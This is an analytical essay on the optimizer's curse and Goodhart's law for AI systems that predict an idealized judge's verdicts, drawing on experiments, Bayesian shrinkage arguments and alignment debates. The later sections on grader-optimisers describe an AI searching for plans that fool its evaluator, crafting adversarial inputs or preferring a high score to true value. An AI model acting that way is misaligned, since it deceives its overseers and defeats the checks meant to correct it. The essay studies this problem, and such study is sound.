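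| Method | Simulations that gave a score (low, nominal, high load) | Final recommendations that gave a score |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0%, 26%, 37% | 0, 4 and 5 of 10 |
| Selection | 0%, 27%, 35% | 0, 4 and 5 of 10 |
| Guided | 4%, 77%, 77% | 6, 10 and 10 of 10 |

The simulation failed to complete for most of the wings that the learned model scored highest. The model had been trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicted high scores in regions where the simulation tends to fail. Choosing more carefully among the stored wings made almost no difference, because the search had already filled the store with wings overrated in this way.

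The results also suggest that an estimator's warnings can fail along with its estimates. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on wings from the original data. On wings that the optimisers proposed, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75, depending on the load and the classifier, and were useless at low load.

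However, a failed simulation does not show that a wing is bad. Across the whole study, 4,009 of 6,629 requests returned no score, some only because they ran out of time. When Yang and colleagues changed a setting in the program that prepares wings for simulation, the program accepted 605 of 1,913 wings that had previously failed at that step. The "no feedback" method's recommendations that did return a score were also excellent, averaging 33.2 at nominal load against 33.0 for the guided method. So there is strong evidence that the search moved to places where the predictive model did not reliably predict whether a wing would get a score, but much weaker evidence that it moved to bad wings.

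One run that the researchers chose to discuss shows overrating more directly. An AI agent tested a wing with a predicted score of 18.30, and it scored 16.04 in simulation. The agent's next wing had a higher predicted score, 19.08, but a lower simulated one, 15.74.

### Estimates that leave something out

An estimator may also omit something that matters to the judge. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when this does harm, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the state of the world has several features, each of which adds value and uses limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of them. As a search approaches the state the proxy rates highest, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because the resources it uses could always go toward increasing a feature the proxy counts.

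Suppose the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each and a value of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness reaches x = 4.25 and y = 0. Whether this makes the world worse depends on where it started, even though all the beauty is lost. The value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

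Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of value, the feasible worlds with at least that much value form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest level. By this second argument, the condition fails for a judge who scores options from 0 to 1.

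Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible world keeps some feature the proxy omits above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now. Actual Balance holds for the world that starts with 3 of each feature but not for the one that starts with 2 of each.

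For a predicted verdict, Actual Balance is easy to believe about features that people already recognise as important. For example, if an estimator ignored the natural world, most people would expect a wise judge to rate any future without a natural world below the present. Actual Balance is much harder to assess for a feature whose importance the judge would discover only after centuries of thought. Such a feature is the most likely to be missing from the estimator, and nobody today can say how much its loss would matter.

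Harm can also occur without Neth's conditions. In the search through 1,000 plans, the estimator omits nothing, yet a larger search can lower the verdict. His main model leaves out uncertainty, so it describes an AI that treats its proxy as everything of value, rather than one that suspects the proxy is incomplete. The result applies only to the end of an optimisation and gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins.

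One remedy he considers is to stop optimising when true value starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This requires people to know whether true value is rising or falling, even if they cannot measure it.

### What a falling curve requires

Gao and colleagues could see the decline because their gold model also scored the answers that the proxy scored. Wahi set the true rewards in advance, and Yang and colleagues ran the simulations. An AI that predicts the verdicts of an evaluator that is never run has only its estimates. With evaluator A, those estimates are 0.30, 0.47, 0.78, 0.93 and 1.00, and the AI can't tell from them that it should stop at eight draws.

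In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, the limit on the gain from optimising falls to zero when there are no comparisons to learn from. The model assumes that knowing one option's value doesn't help predict another's, and that the comparisons are the only evidence. An AI predicting an idealized judge has other evidence, such as people's quick judgments, so it may do better. But without any verdicts to compare with its estimates, nobody can measure how much better, or tell whether its search has already passed the peak.

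## Whether correct Bayesian estimates remove the curse

In the search through 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, the AI took an estimate of 7.9 at face value. A careful statistician would lower that estimate before choosing, because verdicts have a standard deviation of 1. A verdict of 7.9 is therefore practically impossible, whereas an error of that size is not unusual for an unfamiliar plan. Smith and Winkler proposed this correction in the paper that named the curse, and it removes the curse completely if its assumptions hold.

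### Why a correct expectation does not disappoint

Let I stand for everything the AI knows, including its first, unadjusted estimate of every option. Suppose that its final estimate of each option is the expected verdict given all of this knowledge:

S(a) = E[V(a) | I]

The 2019 blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is zero when the Bayesian estimates are correct. We call the chosen option c.

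1. The AI chooses c by comparing its estimates, which depend only on I. Once I is fixed, c and S(c) are fixed too.
2. Given I, the verdict on c averages E[V(c) | I], which is S(c) by definition. The expected disappointment given I is therefore zero.
3. This is true whatever I happens to be, so the average over everything the AI might have known is also zero.

In symbols, E[S(c) − V(c)] = E[S(c) − E[V(c) | I]] = 0. The first equality uses iterated expectation, which means averaging in two stages. The proof does not depend on the number of options or the shape of the errors, so an AI could search a million plans and still expect no disappointment.

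This is consistent with Ben-Haim's proof that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because the two proofs use "unbiased" differently. In Ben-Haim's proof, it means that options with a verdict of 2 have estimates that average 2, while in the Bayesian proof it means that options with an estimate of 2 have verdicts that average 2. Smith and Winkler, in a passage a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explain that the Bayesian version is the right one for making choices because the chooser knows the estimates but not the true values.

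The blog post also proves that no other rule based on the same knowledge can choose better on average. Any such rule picks some option j, whose expected verdict given I is S(j), and c has the highest S.

### Shrinkage

Write R(a) for the unadjusted, or raw, estimate and m for the average verdict across all options. If verdicts and errors are normally distributed and independent, the expected verdict is

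S(a) = m + k · (R(a) − m)

where k is the variance of the verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts plus the variance of the errors. This is shrinkage. If the errors are tiny, k is close to 1 and the raw estimate hardly changes. If they are huge, k is close to 0 and the AI falls back on the average.

| | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 3.6 | 7.9 |
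| Standard deviation of errors | 0.5 | 5 |
| k | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The AI now picks the familiar plan, and the average verdict on its choice rises from 0.5 to 2.9. The choice changes because the two groups have different values of k. If all the errors had the same spread, shrinkage would only lower the verdicts the AI expects, without changing the ranking.

Now suppose the AI wrongly believes that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every plan, so it multiplies every raw estimate by 0.8. The unfamiliar plan's estimate drops to 6.3, still far above 2.9, and the plan wins as often as it did without shrinkage. The two cases use the same formula and differ only in the AI's beliefs about its errors.

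### Where the prior comes from

The AI computes S(a) from its own prior, so the proof guarantees zero average disappointment only if that prior matches the actual distribution of verdicts. If the AI thinks that verdicts could be almost anything, for example, its prior is nearly flat, k is close to 1, and it chooses by its raw estimates. The winner then disappoints because the prior doesn't match the actual distribution.

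For example, in the search through a thousand options, verdicts and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, and the winner had an average raw estimate of 4.58 and an average verdict of 2.29. An AI that assumes verdicts have a standard deviation of 2 will use k = 0.8 instead of 0.5 and predict a verdict of 3.7 for the winner on average, which is 1.4 too high.

The best reply is that the AI can learn much of its prior from the raw estimates, an approach statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper used it, as did an article he published a year later.

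A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposed a game that illustrates the curse. Ten boxes contain gold coins. Each label gives the number of coins plus noise, which is the difference between two dice rolls, and states how many sides the dice had. One label says 50 and has almost no noise. The other nine used twenty-sided dice and say 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so a player who chooses the highest label, 60, gets fewer coins than the box marked 50 would have given.

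The player can work out most of this without opening a box. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would account for 66.5 of that, so the contents can't differ much and k is about 0.07. Shrinking 60 towards the labels' average of 48.6 gives 49.4, so she takes the box marked 50. An AI could similarly learn how widely verdicts vary without seeing one.

But the player needed to know how noisy the labels were. Without knowing about the dice, the player could attribute the labels' variance of 72 entirely to the contents or entirely to noise, and k could be anything from 0 to 1. An AI could try to separate the two by estimating each verdict with two different methods and treating whatever the two estimates agree on as real. If the methods share errors about the judge, the AI will count those as real too. In the search through a thousand options, if half of each method's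 error variance is shared, the AI calculates k = 0.75 and expects the winner to be worth 3.4, when it is worth 2.3.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He objects that the argument treats the AI's prior as objectively correct. A common weaker assumption, realizability, is that at least one of the hypotheses the AI considers is true. If none is, the AI's beliefs may keep swinging back and forth as evidence arrives, and its estimates may stay systematically wrong.

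Even if one of the AI's hypotheses is true, the AI may choose a plan that scores badly under it. Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.4 to the correct account of what the judge values and 0.6 to a mistaken one. Plan A would score 0 on the correct account and 1 on the mistaken one, while plan B would score 0.5 on both. Plan A has the higher expected verdict, 0.6 against 0.5, so the AI chooses it and gets 0. Demski concludes that a correct hypothesis with a probability below one half is not guaranteed to have any influence on the choice.

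Stuart Armstrong, whose claims about Bayesian uncertainty prompted the essay, replied in the comments. He defines the AI's goal by a process, so the correct goal is by definition among the AI's hypotheses, as long as it considers a large enough set. This reply suits idealized judges, because the AI can hold "whatever this process would conclude" as a hypothesis from the start. He also argued that human values involve steep losses when something important disappears, which limits how much the AI will sacrifice. If the judge would give plan B 0.9 instead of 0.5, because B keeps everything essential, the AI prefers B even while unsure which account is correct. This works only if the AI knows that the losses are steep, and Armstrong says designers must include that information.

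### Knowing where the errors are

Yudkowsky accepts the Bayesian remedy in principle but objects in *Goodhart's Curse* that it assumes perfect estimates of variance as well as a perfect prior. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a wide search will tend to find it. The table below uses the two groups of plans to show how much this matters. Errors on unfamiliar plans have a standard deviation of 5, but the AI may believe otherwise, though it is right about everything else.

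| What the AI believes the standard deviation is | Unfamiliar plan wins, 1,000 plans | Unfamiliar plan wins, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 (correct) | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

With this remedy, an AI usually makes the right choice even if it thinks its errors are less than half their real size. But this tolerance shrinks as the search grows. An estimated error size of 1.5 protects the AI in most searches through a thousand plans but is useless in a search through a million.

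A defender of the remedy can go further, because the AI doesn't need to know which plans are unfamiliar. Suppose it can't tell the groups apart but correctly believes that 1 plan in 100 is unfamiliar. A very high raw estimate is then evidence that a plan belongs to the unreliable group:

| Raw estimate | Chance that the plan is unfamiliar | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3.3 | 12% | 2.3 |
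| 4.0 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 5.0 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 7.9 | nearly 100% | 0.3 |

The AI therefore skips the plans with the highest raw estimates and picks one with a raw estimate of around 3.3. Its choice is worth about 2.3 on average. That is less than the 2.9 it could get by telling the groups apart, but much better than 0.5.

The AI's beliefs still have to be roughly right. If it thought that only one plan in a million was unfamiliar, it would still reject a raw estimate of 7.9, but it would value a plan with a raw estimate of 5.5 at 4.3, when such a plan is almost certainly unfamiliar and worth about 0.2. The simple formula with a fixed k is worse, because it assumes normal errors, and an AI using it never distrusts an estimate for being too high. Like Kwa and colleagues, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the errors determines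 whether optimising a measure backfires. An AI that assumes a thin tail when the real one is long will trust very high estimates that it should reject.

*AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up of a project on milder forms of optimisation, explains why such beliefs are hard to get right. The best actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have good data about true value, so the AI has to rely on its prior beliefs about how reliable its estimates are in a region where nobody has tested them.

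Demski trusts calibration more than priors. A calibrated forecaster compares its past estimates with results, and if options it rated 8 usually turn out to be worth 5, it lowers such estimates. He thinks this deals with much of the regressional problem but not with extreme values, because they rarely appear in past results. If the evaluator is never run, the forecaster has no verdicts to compare its estimates with.

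### An expectation that nobody can compute

The proof also requires the AI to calculate E[V(a) | I] exactly. For a judge such as Christiano's 2012 simulation, the definition alone determines every verdict. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what a reasoner knows, so a perfect Bayesian who knew the definition would have S(a) = V(a) for every option and no error to correct. A real AI can't finish the calculation, so it is uncertain about the verdicts and can't calculate the perfect Bayesian's expectation either.

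The AI has only an approximation of the correct Bayesian estimates, and the search can exploit the errors in it. Suppose the AI shrinks its raw estimates of a thousand familiar plans correctly but adds a small, independent computing error to each, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The winning plan's estimate averages 3.06, of which about 0.31 is computing error, so the plan's true value falls short of its estimate by about 0.31 on average. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected more generally that adjusting the estimates just produces new estimates, which may have the same problem.

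The disappointment of 0.31 is much less than the 7.4 that the AI began with, so approximation alone does not ruin the argument. If the computing error is at most 0.1 on every option, the expected disappointment cannot exceed 0.1, and the chosen option's expected verdict is within 0.2 of the best available. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) prove related bounds on how much Bayesian decision makers lose when they treat an analyst's approximate probabilities as exact.

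However, such a guarantee needs a limit on the error for every option the search might reach. A small average error is not enough, because a wide search finds the options with large errors. To know the limit, the AI would have to know roughly what the exact calculation would have given. Logical induction doesn't provide this, since its guarantees concern the long run. Kosoy could construct optimal predictors only for problems that come with their answers.

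### Evidence that the search throws away

An AI can also lose the guarantee by forgetting how it obtained its evidence. Suppose it estimates a verdict by simulating a short deliberation, which gives the true verdict plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. It runs one simulation for most plans, but for a plan it finds interesting, it runs ten and keeps only the most favourable result.

If that plan is worth 0, the best of the ten results averages 1.54. If verdicts also have a standard deviation of 1, the AI halves this, as it would for a single result, and values the plan at 0.77. If it had used all ten results, its estimate would have averaged 0. Plans the AI tries repeatedly therefore look better than plans it tries once.

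The remedy is to put everything in I, including the nine discarded results. The AI then needs no special correction for having searched widely. The proof still holds if the AI stops searching as soon as it finds something it likes, or examines promising plans more closely than others. This is an advantage over rules that require the AI to count the options it compared. Including everything also means that the AI can't estimate each option in isolation, because the other estimates are evidence about what verdicts are generally like, as the labels on the nine boxes were.

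Keeping track of everything takes a lot of work in a large search. A method that takes less work is to make two estimates of each option from separate evidence, choose by one, and use the other to value the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the expected disappointment is then zero, provided that the second estimate is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first one's. Researchers use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The standard method, Q-learning, values an action partly by the highest estimate among the actions that could follow it, so it tends to overestimate. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best next action with one set, and values it with the other. A reinforcement learning system can get separate evidence by collecting more rewards, but an AI predicting a judge that nobody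 runs cannot.

### What symmetric errors imply

*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that an AI which knows its estimates are imperfect need not be cautious. Suppose that, given its estimates, the AI considers every pattern of errors exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which each overrated option is underrated by the same amount. The possible errors on each option then cancel out, so the expected verdict on option a equals its estimate, S(a), and the AI should choose the option with the highest estimate. No further shrinkage is needed, because the symmetry already describes the AI's beliefs after it has seen its estimates.

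To justify caution, the AI needs a reason to think its errors are lopsided. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose real goal is nails, but whose AI counts straight pieces of metal. As the AI grows more powerful, it produces more metal and fewer nails. If the error ran the other way, the owner would really want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, and maximising metal would serve that goal even better than the AI estimates. Because nobody thinks a factory owner wants this, the two errors are not equally likely.

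He then works out how much follows from knowing only that maximising does harm. Let d be a default option, such as doing nothing, and let m be the option with the highest estimate. If d is really better than m, then V(d) > V(m). Replacing each verdict with the estimate minus its error gives

e(m) − e(d) > S(m) − S(d)

If m's estimate is 5 and d's is 1, the AI must be overrating m by at least 4 more than it overrates d. A more powerful optimiser finds options with higher estimates, so the right-hand side grows and the condition rules out more possibilities. An AI that takes the condition into account no longer simply maximises S.

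A commenter replied that this may achieve very little. The condition implies that the AI has overrated m, but unless errors on different options are connected, it gives no information about another plan with an estimate of 4.9, so the AI would just switch to that plan. Armstrong agreed that people probably know quite a bit more than this and that the AI needs the extra information. In *The reverse Goodhart problem* he gives a case where the error is in the opposite direction. If someone's real goal is everyone's total welfare, and an AI follows the more conservative rule of maximising the welfare of the worst off, optimisation can turn out better than the rule suggests.

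For predicted verdicts, useful knowledge might be that the estimator learned only from ordinary plans, or that it leaves out something the judge cares about. Unlike a general warning that the estimator is imperfect, either fact gives some indication of which options the AI overrates.

### Gains that were not there

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tests how well the usual checks detect when these assumptions fail in practice. It studies decisions such as which city to send a refugee to, where analysts train a model to predict the result of each choice, pick the choices with the best predictions, and then use predictions to report the gain. It surveys 55 papers that reported such gains in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. All but two relied on a model's predictions to value the new decisions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen them.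 The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate.

The paper then simulates the refugee problem so that every possible assignment produces the same expected employment. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work depends on personal characteristics and location, but a given location changes everyone's chance by the same amount, and each of the 43 locations takes a fixed number of people. The researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The standard method gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

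The models were accurate and well calibrated, and the historical placements were random. Valuing the assignments with models retrained on resampled data didn't reliably help. It removed most of the false gain for one type of model, left a large part of it for another, and increased it for a third. The size of the bias also depended on the details of the simulation, so the 60% is not a general estimate of how much such studies exaggerate.

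An example from the paper shows why held-out data can fail to help. Suppose that the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line is very accurate on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. But its highest prediction is 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is 0. If the analyst fits a second line to separate data, it will be the same line and give the same wrong prediction.

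That line has the wrong form, but the paper shows that a model with the right form can fail too. Suppose a refugee's result equals a personal score x wherever she lives, and nearly everyone in the data went to city B. The data can't show whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, splits the effect equally between the two explanations. It predicts correctly for people in B. But for someone with a score of −1, it predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in city A, so it recommends A even though her result would be −1 in either city.

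Ridge regression gives the same answer as a Bayesian whose prior for each effect is a normal distribution centred on zero. The predicted gain is correct on average over the worlds possible under this prior, but it is wrong in the world of the example, and no amount of similar data from B would reveal the error. This is consistent with the proof that correct expectations never disappoint, and it shows that a model can pass tests of accuracy, stability and calibration even though its prior fails to match the world where it matters.

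Analysts can validly check a new policy by looking at the refugees whom chance had already sent to the city it recommends and seeing how many found work, giving more weight to the less likely placements. This check was unbiased in the simulation, but with 43 cities, too few refugees had been sent to their recommended city, and the estimates varied too widely to be useful. The paper doesn't prove that the published matching methods fail. After receiving its criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams produced new estimates of this model-free kind to support its gains.

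That reply was possible because some refugees had gone to the recommended cities and somebody had recorded whether they found work. For a judge that nobody can run, there are no recorded verdicts to reweight. The AI's developers can only estimate the value of its choices with another model of the judge, and that method produced an estimated 60% gain where there was none.

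## Wanting the verdict or wanting a high estimate

An AI that shrinks a suspicious estimate does so because it wants to know the verdict. An AI could instead want the estimate itself to be high. Both kinds choose the same plans while the estimates are accurate, so their developers might not notice which kind they have built. They behave differently once they suspect that a plan is overrated.

### Two responses to one suspicion

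Suppose a city that often floods asks an AI to choose between a sea wall and a tidal barrier. The idealized judge is a planner who would think about the choice for two hundred years. The AI has a fixed estimator that predicts her verdicts, and it gives the wall 6 and the barrier 9. But the AI has noticed that the estimator overrates plans with long environmental annexes, and the barrier's annex is 400 pages long. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the annex explains the high score and the verdict would be 1, and a 20% chance that 9 is right. The expected verdict on the barrier is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The AI has no doubts about the wall's score, so the expected verdict on the wall is 6.

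| | AI that aims at V | AI that aims at S |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict it expects on the barrier | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Its choice | Sea wall | Barrier |
| What it gains by finding out whether the 9 is right | 0.6 | Nothing |
| How it uses what it knows about annexes | It discounts plans that have long ones | It makes them longer |

An investigation is worth 0.6 to the AI that aims at V. That AI would then choose the barrier if the 9 was right and the wall if it wasn't, which would raise the average verdict from 6 to 6.6. The AI that aims at S would choose the barrier either way.

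The two AIs have the same beliefs about the barrier, so teaching them more about the estimator's flaws would not make them agree. The AI that aims at V would avoid more mistakes, while the one that aims at a high estimate would find more ways to raise its score.

The difference shrinks if the estimator uses everything the AI knows. The estimate for the barrier then drops to 2.6, and both AIs choose the wall. But an AI that wants its future estimates to be high still has a reason to avoid bad news. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this with two versions of a man called Bill. One finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone, and considers whether to call the police. The other wants only to believe that he owns diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself.

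Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, described how an agent that aims at an ideal standard might treat its own evaluator. The agent can use its evaluator to score the plan "search very widely and do whatever you score highest". If the evaluator accounts for its own flaws, it predicts that this search would find a plan it overrates and gives the proposal a low score, so the agent doesn't search that way. The agent would also replace the evaluator with one it believed to be more accurate.

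Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, doubted that this describes people. He had no specification of his own ideal standard that he would consider safe to optimise for. One candidate is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but he had first read about that on a blog, and he asked what he could have been approximating before then. Designers who use an idealised judge at least give the AI a definition of V to aim at, but they still have to make the AI care about what the definition refers to.

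### Turner's argument against aiming at evaluations

In 2022 Turner argued that designers should not build an AI whose aim is a high evaluation, which he calls a grader-optimiser. In his main example, people want an AI to make diamonds. One part of the AI, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers want the actor to care only about the grader's score. His argument can be set out in five steps:

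1. A score is different from the thing it is about. A smart person's best guess at how many diamonds a plan will produce is not a diamond.
2. An actor that works as its designers intend wants only high scores. It will make diamonds only when that helps it get them.
3. If plans can be long and varied, some will get very high scores without producing diamonds. For example, a plan might contain an argument that confuses the grader. Researchers call such plans adversarial inputs.
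4. Nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. Turner was about 95% confident of this, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent.
5. A capable actor will therefore find plans that fool the grader and prefer them to honest plans. This will happen even if its training went exactly as the designers intended.

Turner concludes that designers should make the AI care about diamonds directly. The argument depends heavily on step 4, which is a forecast. If the grader had no flaws that the actor could find, an actor that wanted only high scores would still make diamonds.

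The argument applies even if the actor can't tamper with the grader. Turner gives the example of grading a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so an AI can't tamper with him, but it can still search for a plan that he would rate highly for a bad reason. Christiano thought Turner had mixed up graders that exist in the world with graders that only assess plans inside the AI. Turner replied that he had meant only the second kind and offered to make this clearer.

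Turner doesn't object to grades in training, since someone can reward an AI for touching a diamond without making it want rewards. He also doesn't object to comparing plans. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser. That person would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

To show how the two aims differ, Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her child cares about. One version of the child cares about working hard and behaving well, and the other cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first both do their homework. Then the second child notices that his model of his mother rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. Much later, he discovers that the model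 returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9 if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees. The first child may also discover this trick, but he has no use for it because it doesn't help him work hard.

This example helps to answer the objection that every goal people give an AI will be slightly wrong. Turner compares two fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He expects that both would still make diamonds even if they became vastly more intelligent. He doesn't expect this of an AI that wants high evaluations of diamond plans. In his view, the evaluations are not even a close substitute for diamonds.

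### Designs that search for their own mistakes

Turner and Garrett Baker make a companion argument about an AI that considers every possible plan and carries out the one its evaluator scores highest. Even if the evaluator is meant to represent the AI's own values, the search includes the most misleading plans that exist, and the evaluator must score all of them correctly. The statistical selection for the evaluator's errors is then as strong as it can be.

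Suppose the evaluator is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner and Baker think some plan, among the enormous number possible, would impair all of these people and make them stop early and write down a huge number. Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code instead of reading it. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

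Turner and Baker noticed that simpler goals don't seem to make the problem easier. If a superintelligent actor can choose among real-world plans, they expect it to exploit a grader that scores them on petting dogs or planting flowers just as it would exploit one that scores them on human values. They took this as evidence that the difficulty comes from the design. They also regard the design as wasteful, because one part of the system works to fool another, which works to avoid being fooled. Yudkowsky, whose *non-adversarial principle* they cite, compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

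A reader pointed out that no plan can fool a grader that gives 1 to sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and restricted his claim to cases where people want a plan that they could not have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble when the AI has only a few actions to choose from. If an AI picks one of four buttons, its grader has only four options to score correctly. If it can answer in 300 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible answers, and the grader has to avoid overrating any of them, even though most are nonsense.

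This distinction matters for Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose actions by predicted approval. A defender argued in an earlier discussion that such an agent follows its predictor's advice at each step instead of maximising a signal over time, so a worse predictor should make it less useful but not dangerous. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, quotes a sceptic who points out that the agent still takes the action with the highest score. The usual defence is that the agent won't search for extreme scores because the overseer would disapprove. The sceptic replies that unless someone specifies the mathematical procedure the agent would use instead, that procedure may turn out to be the same search with the same problems. Turner's position is compatible with both views, since he considers the danger small if the actions are simple but expects serious adversarial inputs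 if an action can be a three-paragraph text.

### Whether planning can do without this search

Christiano objected that planning may be an essential ingredient of powerful AI. If so, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans unless someone can dissuade them, and other systems may learn to plan this way. Alignment researchers would then have to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Turner answered that he objected to designs that require a grader to withstand every plan the AI could think of, not to planning itself. He added that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you", and he did not claim to have a method that gives the benefits of search without the risks.

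Dai also worried that an AI that searches less might lose to one that searches more, so it would be better if alignment did not require giving up the search. Turner thought the opposite, because an AI that examines every plan wastes effort on defending itself against its own bad ideas. Charles Foster, who had read a draft of Turner's essay, explained how an AI could notice this problem. An AI that tries every plan predicts the results of carrying out each one, but not the results of generating plans in this way. If it did, it would foresee that the search would end in a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would choose a different method.

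Turner suggests that an AI could think of a few plans and choose among them, as people do, instead of searching exhaustively. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't make the AI safe by itself. Some process selects those few plans from a vast number of possibilities, and that process may favour overrated plans as strongly as an explicit search would. For example, a plan generator trained for a year on its evaluator's scores could produce an adversarial plan on its first attempt.

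Turner agreed that most of the choosing happens before the comparison, in habits of thought and in decisions about what to consider next. He thought an agent that cares about diamonds would use these decisions to avoid ideas likely to fool it. Dai was less confident, because people who consider very few plans still join cults and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might also need to search as much as a society does. Turner replied that other people usually design the ideas that fool someone, but he granted that Dai's examples had made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

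Turner also accepted that the child who values hard work can make serious mistakes. One correspondent imagined the boy reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. The boy would overestimate this plan, and it would kill him. Turner claims that the boy wouldn't go looking for such errors. This probably makes errors less common, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many remain or how bad they are.

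### Whether instilled values avoid the problem

Shah's main objection was that training can instil the wrong values just as it can produce a flawed grader. The mother might get a child who values challenges instead of hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, developers who want an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The AI might later fill the universe with quartz. The people who wanted diamonds would be no better off, even though the AI would not be fooling anyone.

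Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers without loving them in an exactly correct way, and a person can lose some of the habits that make up a value and still act on it. In his account, values direct the AI's search, whereas a grader-optimiser directs its search against its grader. Shah accepted that small gaps in a value might do no harm, but he worried about an AI that valued the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds, because it would pursue that thing with all its intelligence.

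Foster argued that to build a grader-optimiser that makes diamonds, developers need both an actor that cares about the grader's score and a grader that the actor can't exploit. To build an AI that values diamonds, they only need to get it to care about diamonds. That AI then has a reason to use its own intelligence to guard against errors in its judgment. Shah did not think that counting requirements settled the question, because two small difficulties can be easier to overcome than one large one. He asked for a story of a grader-optimiser causing a bad outcome that he could not match with a similar story about an AI with its own values. Foster eventually agreed that the advantage was not obvious, but still thought that direct values were more promising on balance.

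Shah also identified an advantage of evaluations. Developers who instil a value have to decide whether to reward diamonds or sapphires, whereas a grader can leave that question open and, for now, rate highest a plan that gives people time to find out which is better. Foster agreed that this was useful. An idealized judge has the same advantage.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, thought Turner's objection applied only to simple graders that never improve and face a very large search. He argued that a grader could learn from its mistakes, and could mark a plan down for seeming suspicious as well as for its predicted results. Small flaws in a grader could also matter as little as Turner says small flaws in values do. For example, Byrnes imagined a grader that compares each plan with a billion graded patterns and averages the results, so that losing a few patterns would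 make hardly any difference. After they discussed it, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He said he meant designs in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises, not every design that includes a grader.

Turner and Baker had already considered improving the grader and the actor together. People usually find it easier to judge a plan than to think of one, so a grader might stay ahead. They doubted that this holds when the actor knows how the grader works and designs its plans to defeat it. Whether the actor would help to improve the grader is a separate matter. As Foster observed, an actor that wants high scores will propose repairs only if

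S(best repair plan) > S(t) for every plan t that tricks the grader

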